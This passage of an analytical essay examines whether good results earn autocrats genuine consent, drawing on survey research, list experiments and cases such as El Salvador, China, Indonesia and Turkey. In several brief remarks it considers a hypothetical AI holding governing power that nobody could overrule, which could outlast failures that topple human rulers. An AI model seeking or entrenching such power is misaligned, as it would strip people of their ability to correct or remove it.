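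Together with Guriev and Treisman's findings, this suggests that growth and safety can make an autocrat popular without making people attached to autocracy. The comparison is rough because the two studies measure different things, and someone can admire their ruler and still tell an interviewer that democracy is the best system. But if AI rule followed the same pattern, good results would win approval for the AI in charge but little loyalty to sustain it after a serious mistake. Of the four survey questions, the one about experts is closest to rule by AI, and people with longer experience of democracy were more opposed to letting experts decide.

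Public support seems to matter most in a crisis. Acemoglu and colleagues found that when economic shocks hit democracies with strong public support, coups and instability were less likely and growth held up better. They regard this as a suggestive correlation, and they found no similar pattern in non-democracies.

### Does failure to deliver explain democratic backsliding?

If good results strengthen democracy, bad ones might explain why so many voters have elected leaders who later weakened it. In democratic backsliding, as political scientists call this process, an elected government typically undermines the courts, the press and the electoral rules that could check or remove it.

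Carothers and Hartnett (2024), in *Misunderstanding Democratic Backsliding*, doubt that poor results are the main cause of democratic backsliding. They examined 12 countries where democracy had eroded over the previous 20 years, focusing on the five years before the election that brought the leader responsible for the erosion to power. Inequality had fallen in eight of the countries and was roughly stable in the other four. Poverty had fallen in nine. Only Brazil, Hungary and Tunisia had suffered a major downturn, while Poland and India had been growing strongly.

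Most of the voters had not asked for less democracy either. By Carothers and Hartnett's count, only Rodrigo Duterte in the Philippines, Donald Trump in the United States and Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil had campaigned on specifically antidemocratic promises. The other winners had generally offered change or reform. Carothers and Hartnett conclude that these democracies' failure to constrain their leaders was a bigger problem than their failure to deliver.

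Fukuyama and his co-authors reply that studying only backsliding countries is biased, because testing whether performance matters also requires looking at countries where democracy held. They combined ten survey sources covering about 650,000 people and compared average satisfaction with democracy from 2009 to 2019 with economic growth over a similar period. People in faster-growing countries were more satisfied, both among countries that had been democratic since 1990 and among those that had moved between democracy and autocracy. In Argentina, Brazil, Greece and Spain, satisfaction fell during economic crises and rose in better times. Fukuyama and his co-authors call this evidence purely descriptive.

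Carothers and Hartnett argued in *Beyond Performance* (2025) that showing why people are dissatisfied with democracy does not explain why it erodes. Democracy has survived in some weak economies and declined in several strong ones.

The objection about bias is correct, but it does not establish that failure to deliver is the primary cause of backsliding. The twelve cases show that backsliding can happen without economic failure. They cannot show that performance makes no difference, because backsliding might still be rarer among countries that perform well. The surveys help explain what makes citizens content, but not what a leader does after winning. Good results probably make a democracy more popular, but popularity alone will not stop a leader who wants to escape democratic limits. Handing authority to an AI that nobody could overrule would remove those limits and rely entirely on the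 results.

Both sides accept that crime can change how people vote. Their shared example is El Salvador.

### El Salvador under Bukele

In 2015, El Salvador had more than 100 homicides for every 100,000 people, among the highest rates in the world. By 2018 the rate had fallen to about 50. Voters nevertheless abandoned the two parties that had long dominated the country's politics and elected Nayib Bukele president in 2019, largely because of violent crime. Carothers and Hartnett point out that homicides had fallen significantly in the three years before his victory. The outgoing government got little credit for this, perhaps because the country was still so dangerous.

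Under Bukele the official homicide rate fell to about 18 per 100,000 people in 2021 and about 2 in 2024. His best-known measure is a state of emergency that began in March 2022, after gangs killed dozens of people in one weekend. It suspended the right to a lawyer on arrest and let the police hold suspects for 15 days, instead of three, before taking them to a judge. CDDRL reports that El Salvador now has the world's highest incarceration rate. In 2025 the legislature, which Bukele's party controls, abolished the limits on presidential re-election.

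Most of the fall in homicides since 2015 came before the emergency, so the emergency's effect is hard to separate from that of whatever was already reducing the violence. The public has credited Bukele anyway. When he ran in 2019 as a reformer who would save Salvadoran democracy, he did not ask for these powers. But by the February 2024 election, voters had lived under the emergency for almost two years, and nearly 85 per cent of them voted to re-elect him.

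That result is probably the best evidence that a large majority will give up legal protections in return for safety. Carothers and Hartnett advise caution about leaders of this kind, because most of them also use the media and state resources to shape opinion. The losses are also uneven. Someone who has never been arrested may feel only the benefit, while an innocent person in prison has lost far more than the average voter.

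Polls in 2026 show little sign that the support is fading:

- In June, a survey by the UCA, a Jesuit university in San Salvador, gave the government a mark of 7.92, according to Diario Co Latino's *Gobierno de Bukele recibe nota de 7.92 en su séptimo año* (2026).
- In July, Benavides (2026), in *Así ven los salvadoreños a Nayib Bukele luego de siete años*, reported from a UCA survey that 87.8 per cent approved of Bukele.
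- In October, the polling firm CID Gallup put his approval at 94 per cent, according to Diario El Mundo's *Bukele aprobado por el 94 % de la población* (2026).
- In December, the newspaper La Prensa Gráfica published a poll in which 88.1 per cent approved and 8.7 per cent disapproved, as Muth (2026), in *Latest poll results in El Salvador*, reports.

Muth writes that the overwhelming majority of people who approve give better public security as their reason. In the same poll, 57.7 per cent called the cost of living bad or very bad. So far, success on security has outweighed disappointment over prices.

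Support looks lower when pollsters ask about the election due on 28 February 2027, in which Bukele is seeking a third consecutive term. La Prensa Gráfica's research unit found that 60.4 per cent thought he would make the best president among the candidates, according to Saldarriaga Valverde (2026), in *El Salvador*. His party had 55.1 per cent, and 41.2 per cent named no party, according to The Rio Times' *Bukele’s Party Holds 55% in Salvadoran Poll* (2026). Some of those who named no party may dislike parties in general, and others may not want to tell an interviewer how they will vote. Few Salvadorans are openly choosing anyone else, since more than nine in ten of the respondents who named a party named Bukele's.

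## Whether reported support amounts to consent

Salvadorans can vote against Bukele, so elections provide some check on what they tell pollsters. Chinese surveys, in which about 90 per cent of people say they are satisfied with the central government, have no such check. Some respondents may be hiding their opposition. Others may approve sincerely but know little about what the government does, or have no way to refuse it, and their approval would then not amount to consent.

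### Satisfaction in the Chinese surveys

The longest independent series of surveys comes from Harvard's Ash Center. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel 2020), a study of support for the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), reports eight rounds of interviews with more than 31,000 people in cities and the countryside between 2003 and 2016. China bars foreign polling firms from surveying people directly, according to the Harvard Gazette, so a Chinese firm conducted the interviews face to face, using a survey the Ash Center designed. Respondents rated each level of government from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 4 (very satisfied). The table shows the percentage who chose 3 or 4.

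| Level of government | 2003 | 2009 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 86.1 | 95.9 | 93.1 |
| Provincial | 75.0 | 89.2 | 81.7 |
| County | 52.0 | 74.8 | 73.9 |
| Township | 43.6 | 61.5 | 70.2 |

Most of the 93.1 per cent of respondents who said they were satisfied with the central government in 2016 were only fairly satisfied. Just under a third of all respondents were very satisfied, down from 45 per cent in 2009.

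Chinese respondents' satisfaction with government falls at each level from Beijing down to the township, whereas Americans tend to like local politicians better than national ones. In 2003 more than half of the respondents said they were dissatisfied with their township government. People too frightened to criticise any official would not have said so, though criticising a township is much safer than criticising the national leadership.

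Other surveys give similar figures. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, cite the 2018 World Values Survey, in which 94.6 per cent of Chinese respondents trusted the national government. Such surveys have continued under Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, but in a tighter research climate, according to China Leadership Monitor. Some recent work avoids the question of approval. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs limited its survey to foreign policy to minimise sensitivities about domestic politics, according to its report *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership*. From April to June 2025 the Council and the Carter Center surveyed Chinese views on international affairs, and Dong, Kafura and colleagues, in *Chinese Public Broadly Confident in China's Economy*, found people generally positive about the economy, though people can be confident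 in the economy without approving of those who run it.

### Preference falsification

Preference falsification means publicly stating a political preference that differs from the one a person privately holds. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, defines the private preference as the position someone would take in a secret ballot. In his model, people deciding what to say in public weigh social rewards against psychological discomfort. The rewards for siding with the government or the opposition grow with that side's apparent support. The discomfort of misstating their views grows with the distance between the stated view and the real one. People disregard whether their choice will change the government, because one person has so little influence on that.

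Each person therefore has a point at which they will switch sides in public. In an invented town of ten people, everyone privately dislikes the ruler. One person will protest alone, two will join once they see two protesters, and the other seven will join at three, four and so on up to nine. At first only one person protests, and a pollster finds 90 per cent support for the ruler. Then the police beat the brother of one of the two people waiting to see two protesters, and she joins the protest. Her joining brings in a third person, who brings in a fourth, until all ten are in the street. The poll taken before the beating could also have come from a town where nine people sincerely supported the ruler.

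Iran is Kuran's main example. In a September 1977 study, the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure. He fell sixteen months later. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as December 1978, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the same explanation to the fall of communism in eastern Europe, arguing that east Europeans had hidden their dislike of their governments and so misled even themselves about whether an uprising could succeed.

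The explanation is easier to apply after the fact than in advance. A government that stays in power for decades may have much hidden opposition or almost none, and researchers need some way to tell which.

### How a list experiment works

A list experiment lets people reveal an opinion without stating it. Suppose researchers randomly divide a sample into two groups. They show one group three harmless statements, such as "I enjoy watching football", and ask how many each person agrees with, but not which ones. The other group sees the same three statements plus "I support the government". If the average count is 2.10 in the first group and 2.75 in the second, the extra statement has added 0.65, so 65 per cent of people agree with it. If 92 per cent say they support the government when an interviewer asks them directly, the gap of 27 percentage points measures the share of people who conceal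 their opinion.

The protection fails for anyone who agrees with none of the four statements, because answering zero reveals that they don't support the government. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements so that few people will reject them all. The subtraction also makes the estimates imprecise. Nicholson and Huang put trust in China's central government at 76.7 per cent, but their margin of error ran from 56 to 97 per cent.

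### List experiments in China

Nicholson and Huang report that Robinson and Tannenberg (2019) found confidence in the central government to be 25 points lower in a list experiment than in direct answers. Hickel, in *Support for government in China*, gives the list estimate as 66 per cent. Robinson and Tannenberg's online respondents were younger, richer, more educated and more urban than the population. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, tried to avoid this problem by setting quotas for age, gender, income and province in two online surveys of about 2,000 people each, in June and November 2020. Nicholson and Huang had surveyed 1,602 people online in 2018, soon after China removed the limit on presidential terms.

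| Study | Opinion | Direct answers (%) | List estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter and colleagues | Supports Xi's leadership | about 95 | 65–70 |
| Carter and colleagues | The government works for the people | 90–94 | about 65 |
| Carter and colleagues | China's system is better than any other they can think of | 85–89 | just over 50 |
| Nicholson and Huang | Trusts the central government | 90.4 | 76.7 |
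| Nicholson and Huang | Trusts local government | 72.3 | 67.0 |
| Nicholson and Huang | Supports removing the term limit (neutral answers excluded) | 59.6 | 37.0 |

Carter and colleagues also asked about fear. In June 2020, 64 per cent of respondents said, when asked directly, that they would not protest against the government, and only 8 per cent of those gave fear of the consequences as their reason. In the list experiment, nearly 40 per cent of all respondents agreed that fear would keep them from protesting. This casts doubt on earlier evidence from Bruce Dickson, who led the study of public goods in urban China. He told The Diplomat (2016) that political fear was only weakly correlated with support for the regime, but he relied on asking people whether they feared retaliation for criticising their leaders, and anyone who hides opposition from an interviewer may hide fear as well.

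People also conceal distrust for reasons other than fear. Nicholson and Huang found that people who habitually adjust their behaviour to impress others overstated their trust in China's central government more than others did. They suggest that trusting the central government is a social norm there, so expressing distrust may feel impolite as well as dangerous.

Carter and colleagues regard their list estimates as upper limits, because people who worry about online surveillance may not trust the list either. They see a sign of this in the lower estimates for statements that implicate the leadership less directly. But those estimates may also be lower because some respondents like Xi better than the system.

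Wenfang Tang found much less concealment. In a nationally representative survey of 2012–13, 92 per cent of respondents said they trusted the central government when asked directly, compared with an estimated 88 per cent in the list experiment. Carter and colleagues object that some of Tang's harmless statements were too easy to check, such as attending a sports match once a week. Interviewers in face-to-face surveys have also seen people count the items on their fingers, which reveals their answers.

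### Putin and the Castro problem

Research on Russia gives a reason to distrust the larger gaps. In *Is Putin's popularity real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) used list experiments in early 2015 to check Vladimir Putin's approval ratings. In January, Russians shown a list of three other politicians said they supported 1.11 of them on average, and those shown the same list plus Putin said they supported 1.92. The difference implies 81 per cent support for Putin, close to the 86 per cent who supported him when asked directly.

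The same researchers repeated the experiment from November 2020 to June 2021 and reported the results in *Is Putin’s popularity (still) real?* (2023). Russia had become more repressive, and the list estimates were now 9 to 23 percentage points below the direct answers. Taken alone, this gap would suggest that many Russians were hiding their opposition.

But the researchers also ran the experiment on people Russians had little reason to lie about. In March 2021, 56 per cent said directly that they supported Fidel Castro, the late Cuban leader, while the list experiment put the figure at 34 per cent. For Leonid Brezhnev, a former Soviet leader, the figures were 61 and 39 per cent. These gaps probably arose because people undercount when a list gets longer, an error known as artificial deflation. It is hard to believe that a fifth of Russians opposed Castro and were afraid to admit it. Frye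 and colleagues think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out some concealment.

If list experiments understated support in China by 22 points, as they did for Castro and Brezhnev, most of the gap found by Carter and colleagues would disappear. (Their article gives the average gap as 28.5 points in one place and 25.5 in another.) But the size of the error in China is uncertain. The Russian interviews were face to face and the Chinese surveys were online, and Frye and colleagues mention an online experiment on Putin in which the error went in the opposite direction. Blair, Coppock and Moor reviewed 21 studies and found that people overstate support for authoritarian regimes by 14 points on average, but their review also relied on list experiments.

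Direct questions therefore probably exaggerate support in China, though nobody has measured well by how much. In the list experiments, at least half of respondents still favour the regime on the general questions about the leader, the government and the system, so fear of giving the wrong answer can't explain all of the approval that Chinese people report.

### Sincere approval without consent

Even if the 65 per cent figure is right and everyone counted in it sincerely approves, their approval alone does not amount to consent.

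Rulers who control information can win approval for a record that people would reject if they knew more about it. The Ash Center surveys cover a period when this control weakened in China. In July 2011 a train disaster at Wenzhou caused outrage on social media, and corruption scandals emerged that summer at the central bank and the Red Cross. News spread on Weibo, a new platform that the state did not fully control. In the survey two months after the disaster, 35.4 per cent of respondents considered local officials clean, down from 42.7 per cent in 2009. The timing suggests a link but does not prove one, because other things also changed in those two years. But if the scandals did lower people's opinion, some of the earlier approval had depended on not knowing about the corruption.

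People may also approve of a government because they know of no alternative. Carter and colleagues asked whether China's system was better than "any other I can think of", and a person's answer depends on how many others they can think of. Someone who has lived under one system all their life and can't read freely about others has little to compare it with.

Rulers can also remove particular alternatives. The three politicians whom Frye and colleagues listed beside Putin in 2015 all led parties that posed as opposition without seriously threatening him. Alexei Navalny did threaten him, and Russian security services poisoned Navalny in August 2020. Police arrested him when he came home the following January. About a fifth of Russians still said they supported Navalny. A high rating for Putin in those years may have shown that people preferred him to the rivals he tolerated, but not how he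 would have done against those he suppressed.

Dependence on the ruler is harder to recognise, because it can look like gratitude. Between 2006 and 2011, the share of China's population with health insurance rose from 43 to 95 per cent. A villager may be sincerely thankful for this and also know that nobody else is offering to pay for the hospital. Pensioners in a democracy depend on the state too, but they can vote out the government and keep their pensions. Approval is much weaker evidence of consent when people can't reject the ruler without risking the service. An AI that ran a country's hospitals, payments and food supply could put everyone in that position, even people who were very happy with it.

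### Approval that follows real gains

Many Chinese people nevertheless have good reasons to approve of their government, and Cunningham and colleagues show that their opinions follow changes in their lives. From 2003 the government of Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao expanded public services for poorer people and inland regions. The share of villagers with basic medical insurance rose from 32 per cent in 2005 to 82.8 per cent in 2011. Between 2003 and 2016, poorer rural residents raised their rating of township government by 0.76 points on the four-point scale, while richer ones raised theirs by 0.42. These differences largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for local social spending, roads and the income gap between town and country. National propaganda alone would probably not produce that pattern.

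People's experience of officials also improved. In each round from 2004, about 15 per cent of respondents had dealt with local officials during the previous year. Among these respondents, the share whose problem officials had completely resolved rose from 19.3 to 55.9 per cent by 2016.

Chinese people can also judge some failures accurately. In June 2016 the researchers compared people's opinions of their local air with pollution readings from the same city on the same day, and the two corresponded closely. People who thought the air was bad also rated local government's environmental work lower.

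Nicholson and Huang similarly conclude from the term limit that trust in the central government is probably largely genuine. They found no evidence that a majority supported removing the limit, even though most respondents trusted the government. People who trust a government but object to one of its most important decisions are not approving of everything by habit.

This evidence is strongest for matters people can observe themselves, such as the cost of seeing a doctor or the smog outside. It is weaker for the central government, which gets the highest ratings although most people seldom deal with it. Even well-informed people may have no alternative and no way to refuse. If AI government brought comparable gains, surveys could show that people valued those gains, but not that they had agreed to be governed by AI.

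## How support breaks down when results fail

Approval that follows real gains can disappear when the gains stop. A hereditary king can still claim the throne by descent after a bad harvest, and an elected president can still point to the votes in a recession, but a ruler who asked people to judge him by prosperity needs a new argument for his authority.

People may also hold such a ruler to promises about things that no ruler controls. Good Authority's *Drought and Democratization* (2010) quotes Jared Diamond's remark that drought got Maya kings into trouble with their peasants because it was "tantamount to the breaking of a royal promise". The kings had claimed to bring rain. People who accepted AI government because it was supposed to prevent disasters might judge it just as harshly after a flood that nobody could have stopped.

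### What downturns do to autocracies

The effect of a recession on an autocracy is hard to measure because a shaky regime scares off investors, and an incompetent one may both ruin the economy and lose its allies. Economists have tried to get around this by studying changes in harvests and incomes caused by the weather, which governments don't control.

Burke and Leigh (2010), in *Do Output Contractions Trigger Democratic Change?*, studied 154 countries from 1963 to 2007, using rainfall, temperature and commodity prices to isolate changes in growth that politics didn't cause. They estimate that a one-year recession that cuts an autocracy's growth by 6 percentage points raises the chance of significant democratic reform in the following year by 8 percentage points. They define such reform as a rise of at least 3 points within three years on the Polity scale of democracy, which runs from −10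 to 10.

Most of the evidence comes from growth lost to bad weather. In their appendix, Burke and Leigh report that each percentage point of growth lost this way raised the chance of reform by about 1.6 percentage points. Growth lost to commodity prices had almost no measured effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect.

Brückner and Ciccone (2011), in *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity*, used rainfall alone to estimate how falls in income affected democracy in sub-Saharan Africa from 1980 to 2004. When rainfall was 10 per cent lower, income per person fell by about 0.8 per cent, and the country's Polity score for democracy rose by about 0.15 points the year after. They estimated that a temporary 1 per cent fall in income adds 1.3 percentage points to an autocracy's chance of becoming a democracy, a large increase on the average of 3.6 per cent a year. Madagascar,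 for example, held free elections after a severe drought in 1990.

The method assumes that rain affects politics only through income. Brückner and Ciccone note that this could be wrong, because floods can stop protesters from travelling, and droughts send young men from the countryside to the cities, where they can organise more easily. But rainfall had no clear effect on democracy in countries where farming was a small part of the economy, which suggests that rain affected politics mainly through income. Ciccone and Ismailov, in *Rainfall, Agricultural Output and Persistent Democratization*, later found that democratic change in the world's most agricultural countries outlasted the bad harvests that set it off.

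These results apply to sudden, temporary shocks in poor farming countries and may not hold elsewhere. When Brückner and Ciccone compared income with democracy across the world, without using rainfall, they found almost no relationship. Krishnarajan, in *Economic Crisis and Regime Breakdown*, studied autocracies from 1875 to 2014 and found that crises destabilised them much less after the 1960s. He also found that long slumps and high inflation are more dangerous to regimes than short shocks, but he studied coups and collapses, which need not lead to democracy.

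Even where downturns do bring reform, people may not have changed their minds about the ruler. Some political scientists have argued that a recession costs an autocracy perceived legitimacy, perhaps because people take it as a sign of incompetence. The economists offer a different explanation, which Burke and Leigh's appendix sets out as a formula. A citizen's expected benefit from protesting, B, is

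B = βpD − (1 − p)C

where D is the political freedom that people would gain if the ruler gave way, β is how much the citizen values it, p is the chance that the ruler gives way, and C is the cost of having protested if the ruler doesn't. The cost is higher when the economy is growing, because a day in the street may mean a day's lost wages.

Suppose a factory worker values freedom at 100, thinks the ruler has a 20 per cent chance of giving way, and expects to lose 30 if a protest fails. Her expected gain is 20 and her expected loss is 24, so she stays at home. Then the factory closes. With no job at risk, she would lose only 20 in a failed protest, and her expected loss falls to 16. She joins the protest, although her opinion of the ruler hasn't changed. On this account, she had acquiesced in the regime while she had a job but had never consented to it.

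The weather studies do not show which of the two explanations is right. People who know that the ruler did not cause the drought have no reason to think less of him, which supports the explanation based on cost. But the Maya peasants seem to have blamed their kings anyway. Both explanations may be partly right.

*Economic growth and political survival* (Burke, 2011) found in data for 160 countries that faster growth helps leaders keep office, and that the effect is similar in democracies and autocracies. But in a democracy, voters can remove a president without replacing the constitution. Failures may also be worse where nobody can remove the ruler. *Political Institutions and Output Collapses*, a study of 123 developing countries from 1971 to 2016, found that collapses in output were more likely to deepen under autocracy.

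### Indonesia, 1997–98

General Suharto took control of Indonesia after 1965, in a campaign against the political left that killed up to half a million people. Bourchier, writing in the month Suharto fell, says the government denied Indonesians democratic freedoms on the grounds that development required it. According to the World Bank's *Indonesia*, the economy did grow, by an average of 7 per cent a year from 1967 to 1997, and the share of people in poverty fell from more than 70 per cent to 11 per cent.

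In July 1997 a financial crisis spread across Asia. A US dollar cost 2,400 rupiah that month and 10,000 the following January, according to The Jakarta Post's *Twenty years after the year of meltdown* (2017). Companies with foreign debts went bankrupt, and millions of people lost their jobs as factories closed. Everyday goods doubled in price, some rose by 500 per cent, and people could no longer afford cooking oil. Bourchier points out that the crash, unlike political repression, hit everyone, including people who had never had trouble with the police.

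Suharto asked the International Monetary Fund for help in October. The fund promised 43 billion dollars, on condition that he abolish monopolies held by his children and friends and cut subsidies on fuel, electricity and food. The subsidy cuts would have raised the prices by which the public was judging him. He agreed and then stalled. On 10 March 1998 an assembly consisting mostly of government appointees gave him a seventh five-year term. He put his eldest daughter and a golfing partner in the new cabinet, and the rupiah fell again.

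By now students were protesting across the country. On 1 May Suharto ruled out political reform for five years, but within two days his ministers were saying it could begin immediately, according to Green Left's *Chronology of a crisis*. Fox News' *Chronology of Indonesian crisis* gives the dates of what followed. On 4 May the government raised fuel prices by up to 71 per cent, and at least six people died in three days of rioting in Medan. On 12 May troops shot four students dead at a protest in Jakarta. An estimated 1,200 people died in riots over the next two days, and mobs attacked many ethnic Chinese Indonesians and their shops.

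Suharto, who had been in Egypt since 9 May, came home to many calls to resign. The army was divided between its commander, General Wiranto, and Suharto's son-in-law, Prabowo Subianto. On 18 May the speaker of parliament, Harmoko, until then a loyal ally, publicly asked him to resign. Two days later fourteen ministers refused to serve in a reshuffled cabinet. Suharto resigned on 21 May and handed power to his vice-president, Jusuf Habibie, who kept many of the same ministers.

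Indonesia's economy shrank by 13 per cent in 1998, according to the IMF, but most Indonesians were still far richer than their parents had been when Suharto took over. A World Bank study described in the Los Angeles Times article *Indonesia Fiscal Crisis Now Seen as Less Severe* found that early reports of a huge return to poverty were exaggerated, and that the urban middle class had suffered most. The newspaper quotes one explanation of the unrest: "Falling into poverty is not what causes social revolution, it's changed expectations". Thirty years of growth had led Indonesians to expect more than Suharto delivered in the crisis.

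Indonesians also had no peaceful way to replace Suharto's government when it failed. In South Korea, which the same crisis hit hard, voters elected an opposition leader in December 1997 and kept their democracy. Suharto had merged the other parties into two tame ones and jailed people who tried to form new ones. Bourchier thinks crowds burned and looted because they had no political organisation to turn to.

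Suharto fell because people he depended on stopped cooperating. An AI that ran the ministries and the police itself would not depend on ministers who could resign or generals who could fall out with each other, so it might stay in power even after a failure as bad as Indonesia's.

### Zero-Covid

In January 2020 the Chinese authorities sealed off Wuhan, the city where COVID-19 first spread. For almost three years they tried to stop every outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns, a policy known as zero-Covid. By late 2022 China had officially recorded little more than 5,000 deaths from the virus, while the United States had recorded over a million. China's leaders presented the contrast as proof that their political system was superior, and Saudi Arabia's supporters made a similar claim for its monarchy.

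The later Omicron variant spread too easily for these methods to contain. In spring 2022 the authorities confined most of Shanghai's 25 million residents to their homes, many of them for about two months, and some ran short of food. On 24 November a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi killed ten people. The city had been under restrictions for more than three months, and many people believed lockdown barriers had delayed the rescue. Officials denied this. Over the next few days crowds protested in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, many holding blank sheets of paper to mock censorship. Some in Shanghai called on Xi Jinping to step down.

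The government dropped most of the restrictions on 7 December. The virus then spread rapidly through a population in which many old people had not had a booster. Several outside estimates put deaths over the following two months at one to two million.

The boast probably made the policy harder to end. Officials had treated mass infection as a Western failure, so preparing the public to live with the virus would have meant giving up their best evidence of good government. The protests may have hastened the change, but lockdowns were already damaging the economy and failing to contain the virus. The same rulers stayed in power after the policy changed, and police later detained some of the protesters.

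### Falling optimism in China

Slower growth has tested the Chinese government less dramatically. *Getting Ahead in Today's China* (Alisky, Rozelle and Whyte) compares national surveys from 2004, 2009 and 2014 with three from 2023, which together had more than 32,000 respondents. Martin Whyte, one of the researchers, recalls in *Perceptions of making it big have waned in China, survey shows* (Feng, 2024) that very large majorities in the earlier rounds said their families were better off than five years before. By 2023, people expected their incomes to grow less. They were markedly more likely to call inequality unfair and to attribute wealth and poverty to unequal opportunities instead of merit.

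Inequality had been rising fast in the optimistic years too. Ren Mu, who teaches international affairs at Texas A&M University, told Feng that Chinese people had not really cared about it as long as they believed they could get ahead. If Mu is right, a slowdown hurts the government beyond the lost income, because it also leads people to object to inequalities they used to accept.

Many respondents to the 2025 survey by Dong and colleagues were still optimistic about their own finances, with 43 per cent expecting to be better off in a year's time and only 8 per cent expecting to be worse off. The two surveys are compatible, because someone can look forward to a pay rise and still think that the rich got their money through connections.

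Alisky, Rozelle and Whyte see no imminent threat to political stability. *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (Truex, 2025) also finds extremely high reported support for the regime, alongside criticism of economic and political conditions under Xi. Krishnarajan's account of how regimes fall may explain how the two can coexist. In it, people first become unhappy with the economy, then blame the regime, then challenge it, and the regime breaks down if it can't resist. Many Chinese people have reached the first stage. Complaints about unequal opportunity come close to the second, but people may blame employers, local officials or the pandemic instead, and those who do blame the leadership may keep quiet.

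### Rulers who outlast ruin

Some rulers stay in power despite results far worse than Suharto's. By November 2008 prices in Zimbabwe were doubling roughly every day. Voters had already punished President Robert Mugabe for the economic collapse, and he finished behind Morgan Tsvangirai in the first round of that year's presidential election. Soldiers and party militias then beat and killed opposition supporters until Tsvangirai withdrew from the second round. Mugabe stayed in office until the army removed him in 2017.

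Robert Mugabe kept power in Zimbabwe through patronage as well as force. From 2000 his government seized land from white farmers, which wrecked much of the country's commercial agriculture but gave him farms to hand out to allies. The policy made the country poorer but him more secure, and a ruler in that position has little reason to change course.

Famine killed at least several hundred thousand North Koreans in the 1990s, and some estimates exceed two million. The government refused to adopt market reforms like China's, which prolonged the shortages but kept food and jobs under state control, so anyone who organised dissent could lose both. North Koreans also had no legal opposition to join, could not freely leave, and had heard since childhood that the Kim family protected them from foreign enemies. The regime's survival is therefore almost no evidence of what they thought of it.

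Autocrats can also survive on money that doesn't depend on the rest of the economy. Krishnarajan found that income from oil and other natural resources protects them in a crisis, because they can still pay for repression and borrow abroad.

### Loyalty in Turkey

Turkey is a harder case for the claim that support follows results, because its opposition competes in real though unfair elections and millions of people tell pollsters that they dislike the president. Between October 2013 and June 2021 the lira fell from about 50 US cents to 12, while approval of President Recep Tayyip Erdogan stayed between 40 and 50 per cent. *A loyal base?* (Neundorf, Öztürk and colleagues, 2021) investigated why, using two online surveys of 5,841 people in May 2021.

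They measured two kinds of support on scales from 0 to 100. One covered performance, such as the government's handling of poverty and security. The other covered values, including national pride, a preference for a strong leader, and agreement that people who fight Erdogan's party, the AKP, are fighting the Turkish nation. Half the respondents read a paragraph about the falling lira, rising prices and unemployment.

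In the first survey, people who had voted for the governing parties scored 4.1 points lower on performance after reading the paragraph, but their support based on values did not change. They rated the economy minister lower, but not Erdogan. In the second survey, the paragraph reduced government voters' willingness to vote the same way again by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. The estimated drop was 1.2 points for those with no attachment to the regime's values and close to zero for the most attached, who instead put more of the blame on outside forces.

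The experiment shows how identity can protect a ruler from the effects of failure, but it may exaggerate the difference between values and performance. Scores for the two were closely related, and agreeing that Erdogan is an inspiring leader, which counted as a value, may partly reflect the good years of the early 2000s. Reading a paragraph of bad news is also a weak test for people who have been paying higher prices for years.

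Identity helped Vladimir Putin in a similar way. His approval reached 89 per cent during Russia's economic slump of 2014–16, after the annexation of Crimea set off a wave of patriotism. An AI that took power because it governed well would start without a nation, a faith or a party history to sustain its support when results failed, although people might become attached to it in other ways.

Erdogan's support withstood high inflation only up to a point. He won re-election in 2023 despite inflation of around 40 per cent. In the local elections of March 2024, with inflation near 70 per cent, his party, the AKP, came second nationally for the first time since it took power. A year later police arrested Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and Erdogan's strongest rival, days before İmamoğlu's party chose him as its candidate for president.

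## How support breaks down while results continue

Suharto's support collapsed along with the rupiah. Other rulers have lost power while their countries were still getting richer, and their cases matter more for AI, because people who favour giving it authority assume that it will keep producing good results. In South Korea in 1987, Tunisia in 2011 and Bangladesh in 2024, protesters defeated governments that had overseen years of growth.

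Writers on revolution have explained such defeats in four main ways. People may come to expect more than even a good government delivers. Prosperity may lead citizens to want a say in how they are governed. The gains may go too visibly to insiders. Or one act of violence or contempt by the government may outweigh all the growth.

### Rising expectations

In 1856, Alexis de Tocqueville argued that France was more prosperous under Louis XVI than under any earlier king, and that this prosperity hastened the revolution of 1789. He thought people bear a hardship patiently while it seems inevitable, but not once they can imagine escaping it. The University of Oregon's *Alexis de Tocqueville, The Old Regime and the French Revolution* quotes his remark that the slightest abuses of power under Louis XVI seemed harder to endure than all the despotism of Louis XIV.

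Suppose a family's income grows by 5 per cent a year, but early success has led them to expect 7 per cent. After ten years their income is 63 per cent higher, but about 17 per cent lower than they expected. They may feel let down by a government that has served them well, though they may also have lowered their expectations, as people often do when forecasts keep failing.

In 1962 the political scientist James Davies proposed a different version, known as the J-curve. He argued that revolutions are most likely when a long period of improvement ends in a short, sharp reversal. Expectations keep rising out of habit while results fall, and the gap soon becomes intolerable. His main cases were a rebellion in Rhode Island in 1842, the Russian Revolution of 1917 and the Egyptian revolution of 1952. Indonesia in 1998 also fits the J-curve well. France may fit it better than it fits Tocqueville's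 account, because the harvest failed in 1788 and bread was extremely expensive by the following summer.

Davies's theory therefore applies to a ruler who produces good results for years and then fails to. Only Tocqueville's theory predicts trouble even if the good results continue. Both theories are hard to test, because after any revolution a historian can say that people had expected too much.

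### Citizens who want a say

In 1959 the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset pointed out that richer countries are more likely to be democracies. *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) sets out the usual explanation for this pattern before criticising it. As an economy develops, work comes to depend on the active cooperation of employees, who know things their superiors don't, and new groups form and organise. Nobody can run such a society by command, and eventually business owners, workers or the wider public rise against the dictatorship.

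In his 1991 book *The Third Wave*, Samuel Huntington described a "performance dilemma" for autocrats who justify their rule by results. They lose support if they fail, but they may also lose it if they succeed, because people no longer need what they offered. A junta that seized power to defeat guerrillas has no obvious reason to stay in power once it has defeated them.

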